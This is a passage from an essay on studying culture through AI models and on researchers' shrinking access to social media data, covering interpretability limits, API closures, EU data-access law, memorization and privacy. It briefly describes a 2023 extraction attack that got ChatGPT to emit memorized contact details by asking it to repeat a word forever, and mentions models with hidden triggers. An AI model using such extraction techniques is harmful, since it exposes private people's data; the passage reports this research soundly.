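All of these methods produce descriptions in human language, so they would miss anything in a model that human language cannot express. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". They also object that most interpretability research starts with a human category and then looks for it in the model, so it is good at finding what models share with people and poor at finding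 anything else. This is a fair criticism of the axes and probes used in most cultural studies.

Their formal argument is that a model with infinitely many internal states would allow more distinctions between those states than finite descriptions can express. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, starting with the shortest, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list could cover every property of the states. We can number some of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, state 2 has exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. This property differs from every property on the list in at least one case, so the list is incomplete.

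The proof is sound but shows very little about language models, because it applies equally to an ideal thermometer. The temperatures it measures also have more properties than anyone could describe, yet nobody concludes that a thermometer has alien concepts. A possible property matters only if the model uses it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that whether xeno-representations exist is an empirical question.

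Real models also have a finite number of states, but a practical version of the argument still holds. If GPT-2 stores 768 activations per token as 16-bit numbers, there are about 10^3,699 possible lists of activations. Its vocabulary allows only about 10^2,351 different descriptions of 500 tokens, so descriptions of that length cannot distinguish all the lists. But most of those lists will never occur, and many differ only by tiny amounts that have no effect on the output.

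The descriptions written by natural language autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variance, but the remainder is not a measure of what words cannot express. The score was still rising slowly with further training, so words could express at least part of what was missing. The length limit and the reconstructor's mistakes must account for some of the rest.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model cannot put some of its own information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger, even though other techniques can detect it. That would be a serious gap in the method, but the trigger could be an ordinary word that any person would understand, in which case it would not be a xeno-representation.

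Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a direction, measure when it is active, and steer along it to change the output without knowing what it represents. They can refer to it by number, as they already can with an unlabeled feature.

The lack of a word for something is weak evidence that people lack the concept. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can easily see and learn the difference. Similarly, one feature in Claude is active on misspelled variables, division by zero and false assertions in code. It had no existing name, but a few examples are enough to understand it. Researchers have also found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is unexpected but easy to understand. Researchers are more likely to publish such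 cases than features nobody understood, so these examples do not show that everything in a model can be described.

A convincing example would need to recur when researchers retrained the dictionary, and steering along it would have to change the model's output consistently. People would then study hundreds of texts on which it was active or inactive and try to predict its activity on new ones. If they learned to do this, the distinction would be within human reach, even if they could not name it or explain how they recognized it. If people from many backgrounds kept failing while a simple probe succeeded, Pierucci and colleagues would have a good candidate.

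## What happens to user data

Suppose that in 2019 a woman in Leeds writes on a Reddit forum about weddings: "We married in the village hall in November. It rained all day, and my gran's sisters made the food." A researcher may collect this post from the platform, as scholars of digital methods traditionally have. A company may train a model on it, which slightly changes the model's weights. Someone may run the post through a finished model and record the activations. Years later, she may ask a chatbot how to tell her family about her divorce, which leaves a chat log on the company's servers.

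| Where the data are | What a researcher has | What she can claim, and about whom |
|---|---|---|
| On the platform | The post, its date, its replies and votes | How the people on this forum talk about weddings |
| In the training text | Weights that the post helped to set | What a model learned from a huge number of writers, few of whom anyone can name |
| In a model's input | Activations or features for this post | How the post compares with other texts in the model's categories |
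| In a chat log | A private exchange with a chatbot | What this user asked of this system, and how it replied |

Researchers have lost the most access to the platform, which is the only place where a post comes with its social setting. There, a researcher can see, for example, that eleven people congratulated the writer on her wedding and one asked why she hadn't married in a church. Training removes the link between the words and the people who exchanged them. Running the post through a model adds that model's associations but doesn't restore the replies.

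### How the APIs closed

Until March 2018, according to *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021), anyone with a few programming skills could collect large amounts of data through a platform's API. Then news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Facebook and other platforms quickly restricted API access, which hurt academics as well as consultants.

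From 2021, Twitter let approved academics collect ten million posts a month (Burnat and Davidson, 2025, *The Accountability Paradox*). Under Elon Musk, the company ended that program in 2023 and charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for a million. The Enterprise plan, for larger volumes, cost $42,000 a month. In April 2026 the company, now called X, replaced its smaller plans with payment per use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). According to its documentation, X limits these accounts to three million posts a month, less than a third of what academics could once collect.

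Reddit began charging for API access in July 2023, at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a project making 50 million requests a year would pay about $12,000. But they also list a free allowance of 100 requests a minute, which comes to over 52 million a year if used continuously. The price may therefore have mattered less than the end of general access to Pushshift, an archive that let researchers search old posts. Reddit's API is built for reading recent posts, so a scholar who wanted every wedding story from 2019 needed the archive. Meta closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

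Burnat and Davidson connect these closures to AI, arguing that oversight shrinks as AI spreads. They pair each restriction with a new use of AI on the same platform, no more than six months apart. The pairing is weak evidence, because large platforms introduce AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall near one. The companies' own actions and statements are better evidence. McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng (2025) report in *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* that Reddit's executives cited AI when they restricted the API, and that the company later licensed its data to Google.

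Demand for posts as training text has also made them harder to study. McGrady and colleagues study YouTube by drawing random samples of videos, which they used to estimate that the site holds about 15 billion. YouTube's API can't reliably provide such samples, so they download the data without asking. Some months after news broke that OpenAI had scraped YouTube, the site blocked their computers at the University of Massachusetts. A Google insider had warned them that a crackdown on AI companies was coming.

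### What the closures did to research

*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The annual number grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023 and then fell by 13%. The fall probably understates the damage, since much of the research published in 2024 used data collected before the paywall. A survey described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) found that the paywall had affected more than 100 projects.

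A broader review of 59 journals, *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, finds that such research roughly tripled from 2010 to the early 2020s, then leveled off and declined between 2022 and 2024. The API closures are a plausible cause of the decline, but they probably didn't start it, because Twitter's paywall dates from February 2023 and social science articles often take more than a year to publish.

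### What EU law gives researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, which nonprofit organizations can request as well as universities. Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, such as how a platform ranks posts. Before researchers can get this data, a national regulator must approve them as "vetted". According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge.

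The Commission designated Reddit under these rules on August 31, 2026, along with ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox, and all three must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. That brings the number of designated services to 28.

The law's main limit for cultural research is that both routes are only for studying "systemic risks", such as illegal content, threats to elections and harm to minors. A project on whether a forum discriminates against some brides might qualify, but one on how people in northern England describe their weddings probably would not, even if the posts are public.

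Applying for non-public data is also slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that requested data from TikTok on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and heard back on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, found that the application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, September 2026) reports from a keynote by Katrin Weller that regulators had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), written the same month, says that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. At least one of these last two accounts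 must be mistaken or use "access" loosely.

Public data are easier to get, though often incomplete. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of Meta's and TikTok's official research tools. The researchers ran controlled accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to them, and then looked for those posts in the tools. Meta's minimum number of followers alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts, so a study that claims to describe Instagram could easily miss people with few followers. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Real users might have seen a different mix of posts, but the gaps are too large to ignore.

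The Commission has begun to enforce the law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million over researchers' access to data. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape it. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to do this. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the plan doesn't define how complete the data must be. X could also still use technical barriers against scraping.

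### Can a model replace the missing posts?

If the posts are expensive or missing, a researcher might ask a model trained on them to write substitutes, such as a thousand accounts of weddings in Leeds. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, classify such text as synthetic data, a category that statisticians have used for decades. Official agencies, for instance, publish artificial records that preserve the statistics of a real population without exposing anyone in it. They build these records to match a particular dataset and can measure how closely they succeed. Developers, however, train language models to predict text, not to reproduce the habits of any particular population.

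Defenders of synthetic participants often reply that every model of society is wrong, but some are useful. Rossi and colleagues answer that a wrong model is useful when researchers know how and why it is wrong, which they rarely do with a language model. Researchers usually test a model by checking whether it reproduces a published experiment. One economist showed that GPT-3 favored the status quo in a budget decision, as people had in a well-known study from 1988. But the model's training data may have included descriptions of that study. Even if it didn't, success on one known result would be little evidence that the model is accurate on a different subject, such as weddings in Leeds.

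The researcher could collect 200 real posts, check the model against them and use the model in place of the missing posts. This would be reasonable if the missing posts resembled the 200. But if the platform withholds posts by people with few followers, the missing posts may differ in the ways she wants to study, and the check would not reveal the difference.

### The weddings in Stable Diffusion

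Munk directly compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data. When he prompted the model for wedding ceremonies in February 2023, it produced brides in white gowns and grooms in suits or black tie. In same-sex couples, both partners wore the same outfit. Munk writes in Anthropology News that the ceremonies took place outdoors among lush vegetation, rarely with a building in sight and never with fallen leaves or snow. The model could produce a church wedding if he asked for one. According to Pilati and colleagues, he then explored the training images and found that the weddings in them were more diverse and quite different from the generated ones.

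He could make this comparison because the nonprofit LAION had published the image collections used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the model's wedding pictures look alike because the training images do. The training data might include a November wedding in a village hall even if the model never produces one.

One possible cause is a setting called guidance. At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε₀), and exaggerates the difference:

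ε = ε₀ + w(ε_c − ε₀)

The usual value of *w* is about 7.5. In theory, guidance multiplies the chance of each kind of image by the probability that it is recognizable as fitting the prompt, raised to the power of *w* − 1, though real guidance only approximates this. Suppose half of the training images for "wedding" are outdoors and half are in halls, and that an outdoor image is recognizable as a wedding with a probability of 0.8 and a hall image with a probability of 0.6. The ratio of outdoor to hall images becomes (0.8/0.6)^6.5, or about 6.5 to 1, so about 87% of the generated weddings would be outdoors.

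Captions could also matter. If people label a Punjabi wedding "Punjabi wedding" and a white-gown wedding just "wedding", the prompt "wedding" will produce a white gown. A researcher could test both ideas by generating images with *w* set to 1 and by counting gowns only among training images captioned just "wedding".

Munk compared outputs with training images, which required open data but not access to the model's activations. His method suggests that such a preference can be understood without a native approach like Anthropic's experiment on Claude, although Pilati and colleagues write that there is "simply no way" to do so.

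### Tracing an answer to the training text

A similar comparison is possible for a few language models. In April 2025, AI2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights phrases in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. Users can click on a phrase to read the documents that contain it.

The training data for the largest model at the time contained about 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to read through for each answer. OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow, much like the entries in a dictionary. The software finds a phrase by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating. Since 2⁴² is about 4.4 trillion, a search takes only about 42 steps.

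Most matches would be uninteresting, because phrases such as "it was a" are common. OLMoTrace therefore estimates the probability of each matching phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, as if they occurred independently. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the text give a probability of one in a million, while three at 0.01% each give one in a trillion. The tool keeps the phrases with the lowest probabilities, which tend to be long or unusual, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

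Suppose OLMo writes a story in which "my gran's sisters made the food", and OLMoTrace finds the post from Leeds. The match doesn't show that the model got the phrase from her. Other people may have written the same words, and the tool may show only some of the matches. The model may also have put the phrase together from thousands of sentences about grans, sisters and food, and might have written it even if she had never posted. A post can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, and OLMoTrace would not find that post. The tool's developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output.

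To establish cause, researchers would have to train the model twice, with and without the post, and compare:

influence = log P(answer | trained with the post) − log P(answer | trained without it)

If the post raises the probability of the phrase from 1.00% to 1.01%, its influence is about 0.01. Retraining a large model for every post would take too much compute, so researchers estimate influence with approximations called influence functions. These also take a lot of compute, and their accuracy is hard to check on large models because checking requires retraining.

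OLMoTrace is still valuable for cultural research. A scholar who finds that OLMo repeats a stock phrase about a village's customs can read the training pages that contain the phrase and see whether residents or travel agents wrote them. With Llama or Gemma, she could only guess, because their developers keep the training text secret.

### What models memorize

In the standard test for memorization, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data, often 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence. A team led by Nicholas Carlini reported in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training text by this measure. Larger models memorized more, and models were more likely to memorize passages that appeared many times in the training data. Longer prompts also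 revealed more memorized text.

Post-training does not remove this text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it often stopped and produced other text, some of which was copied from the web and included people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI has since blocked the trick.

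Memorization is most extreme for famous books. A 2025 study led by A. Feder Cooper found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would continue a passage correctly for 50 tokens at least half the time. This requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5. The model had memorized little of most other books the team tested.

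The model is much less likely to have memorized the woman's post word for word, because the post probably appears only once or a few times in the training data. Memorization would be more likely if the post had gone viral and hundreds of sites had copied it. The post is also too short for the usual test, at around 25 tokens, so researchers might never look for it. A failed test would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't memorized the post, since another prompt might succeed. A model may also encode a fact about someone, such as her divorce, without being able to reproduce any sentence that mentions it.

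### Whether weights contain personal data

Whether a model's weights contain personal data is legally disputed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. If the weights contain such data, people may have a right to see, correct or delete it, and everyone who stores a copy of the model, including a university, may have duties under the GDPR.

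In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. It said that training breaks text into tokens and retains only statistical relations among them, which do not identify anyone by themselves. It considered attacks that recover training text too difficult to change this conclusion. In its view, training a model on personal data and producing an answer about someone both count as processing personal data, but storing the model does not. People can therefore demand corrections to what a chatbot says about them, but have no claims on the model itself.

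The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract people's data directly from the model and that users could obtain such data through their queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and developers have to document why their model passes.

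The board's test fits the evidence better. ChatGPT produced people's contact details even though nobody can point to the weight that holds a phone number. The Hamburg authority would call that a problem with the output. A critic could fairly reply that the output would have been different without those details in the training text, so something in the weights must preserve them. But both views may lead to the same result for an ordinary post that no prompt recovers.

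Later rulings have not settled the matter. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed can be personal for an organization that can restore them but not for one that can't. By that logic, the same weights might contain personal data for Meta, which has the training text, but not for a sociologist who downloads Llama. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR and confirming that companies may train AI on personal data without consent, under their "legitimate interest".

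That November, a Munich court ruled in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics to nine songs, because they reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, since it did not store them. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence of memorized works, whereas Getty accepted that the weights did not hold its pictures. Neither court was applying data protection law, but both cases suggest that a single model can contain some texts and not others.

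### Consent, deletion and credit

The woman in Leeds agreed to Reddit's terms to talk to other brides. McGrady and colleagues describe the mismatch using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity", which people lose when information they shared in one setting is used in another. In 2019, for example, IBM trained a facial recognition system on Flickr photographs. The photographs' owners had licensed them for reuse, but many were upset because they had not imagined this kind.

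In practice, companies mostly let people object to training rather than asking for their consent. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, who could opt out beforehand. Opting out helps people who hear about the plan in time, but it does little for someone whose post was copied to another site years ago, or for people who appear in others' posts and never had an account.

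If she deletes her post, it disappears from Reddit, though perhaps not from web archives or existing training sets. Removing its effect from a model is harder. Retraining without the post would work, but would cost millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the weights until the model stops producing certain information. Later training can sometimes bring the information back, which suggests that these methods partly hide it rather than remove it. A company can also filter a chatbot's answers, but this leaves the weights unchanged. The European Data Protection Board says that authorities may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, but no order can ensure that every downloaded copy is deleted. Those copies let scholars continue their research if a company withdraws its model, but they also make it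 harder for people to have their words removed.

Credit raises a different problem, because one post contributes so little. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its data. Reddit had some 17 billion posts and comments at the time, so an equal division would have given the woman about a third of a cent a year for hers. Citing her post would be hardly more practical, since a model's representation of weddings draws on millions of texts. Crediting groups would make more sense. A scholar who reports how a model represents British weddings could name the forums and archives that supplied the texts, if the developer has disclosed its sources.

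### Chat logs as a new kind of user data

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels that they hide from their friends. A woman might ask a chatbot a question about her divorce that she would never post on a forum. Like retweets, these conversations are digital from the start, but the logs are easy to misread. On a forum, she would be writing to people who could disagree with her. With a chatbot, she may shorten her question or rephrase it because the first answer disappointed her, and the model writes about half of the text or more. A log is therefore good evidence of what someone wanted from a chatbot, but weaker evidence of what they believe or would tell other people.

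Companies have by far the most user data. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their chatbots, based on automatic classification of large samples of conversations, but outsiders can't check the classifications against the original conversations. The best-known public collection, WildChat, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access. These people may differ from ordinary users, and many would probably not have asked about something as private as a divorce knowing that researchers could read the conversation.

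The DSA may open another route in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to request data from OpenAI as they can from social media platforms. However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million EU users of its search function, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. The right to request public data would not cover private conversations. Vetted researchers could request non-public data about a systemic risk, such as harm to users' mental health, but regulators would have good reason to be stricter about sharing intimate conversations than tweets.

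### Does studying models spare the users?

Research on a model's internals arguably intrudes less on the people who wrote its training text than older social media research did on its subjects, who seldom knew they were being studied. A linguist who looks for a politeness direction in Llama doesn't collect anyone's posts, store their usernames or follow them from forum to forum. Pilati and colleagues expect scholars to move toward models that run on their own machines, partly for privacy. Running a model locally keeps the texts a scholar feeds into it off a company's servers, but it changes nothing for the people whose posts the developer had already used.

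The opposing view is that such research still depends on those people and only makes them harder to see. An ethics board that would question a plan to copy ten million Reddit posts may approve a study of a model trained on them without discussion. The people who wrote the posts also lose the chance to object. If a scholar quotes the Leeds post as proof that rural English weddings are gloomy, its author or another reader can reply that the guests enjoyed themselves, but nobody can object in the same way to a direction in latent space.

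Many studies of model internals also use new user data. Tam's probe depended on tweets by members of Congress, and Jørgensen and Hansen's labels depended on posts from Stack Exchange. Politicians can expect people to study their posts, but the same method would work on the posts of private people. A probe that recognizes a writer's religion or sexuality from a few sentences would be a surveillance tool, even if its inventor only wanted to learn about the model.

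On balance, the first view is right about what the researcher does, but it is wrong if it ignores that people wrote the model's training text. A study of how Gemma answers users doesn't need to focus on those people, much as a study of a textbook doesn't need to focus on its writers. But a study that uses Gemma to describe what Turkish or Greek people value makes a claim about real people, so it needs their words or their own judgment as evidence. Researchers can get neither from the weights, so losing access to platforms also weakens the study of models.

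Publishing training data helps the people who wrote it as well as the scholars who study it. If AI2 had used the post from Leeds, its author could find it in the published data, object to a researcher's interpretation of it and ask AI2 to leave it out of the next collection. She would have no practical way of finding out whether Google or OpenAI had used it.
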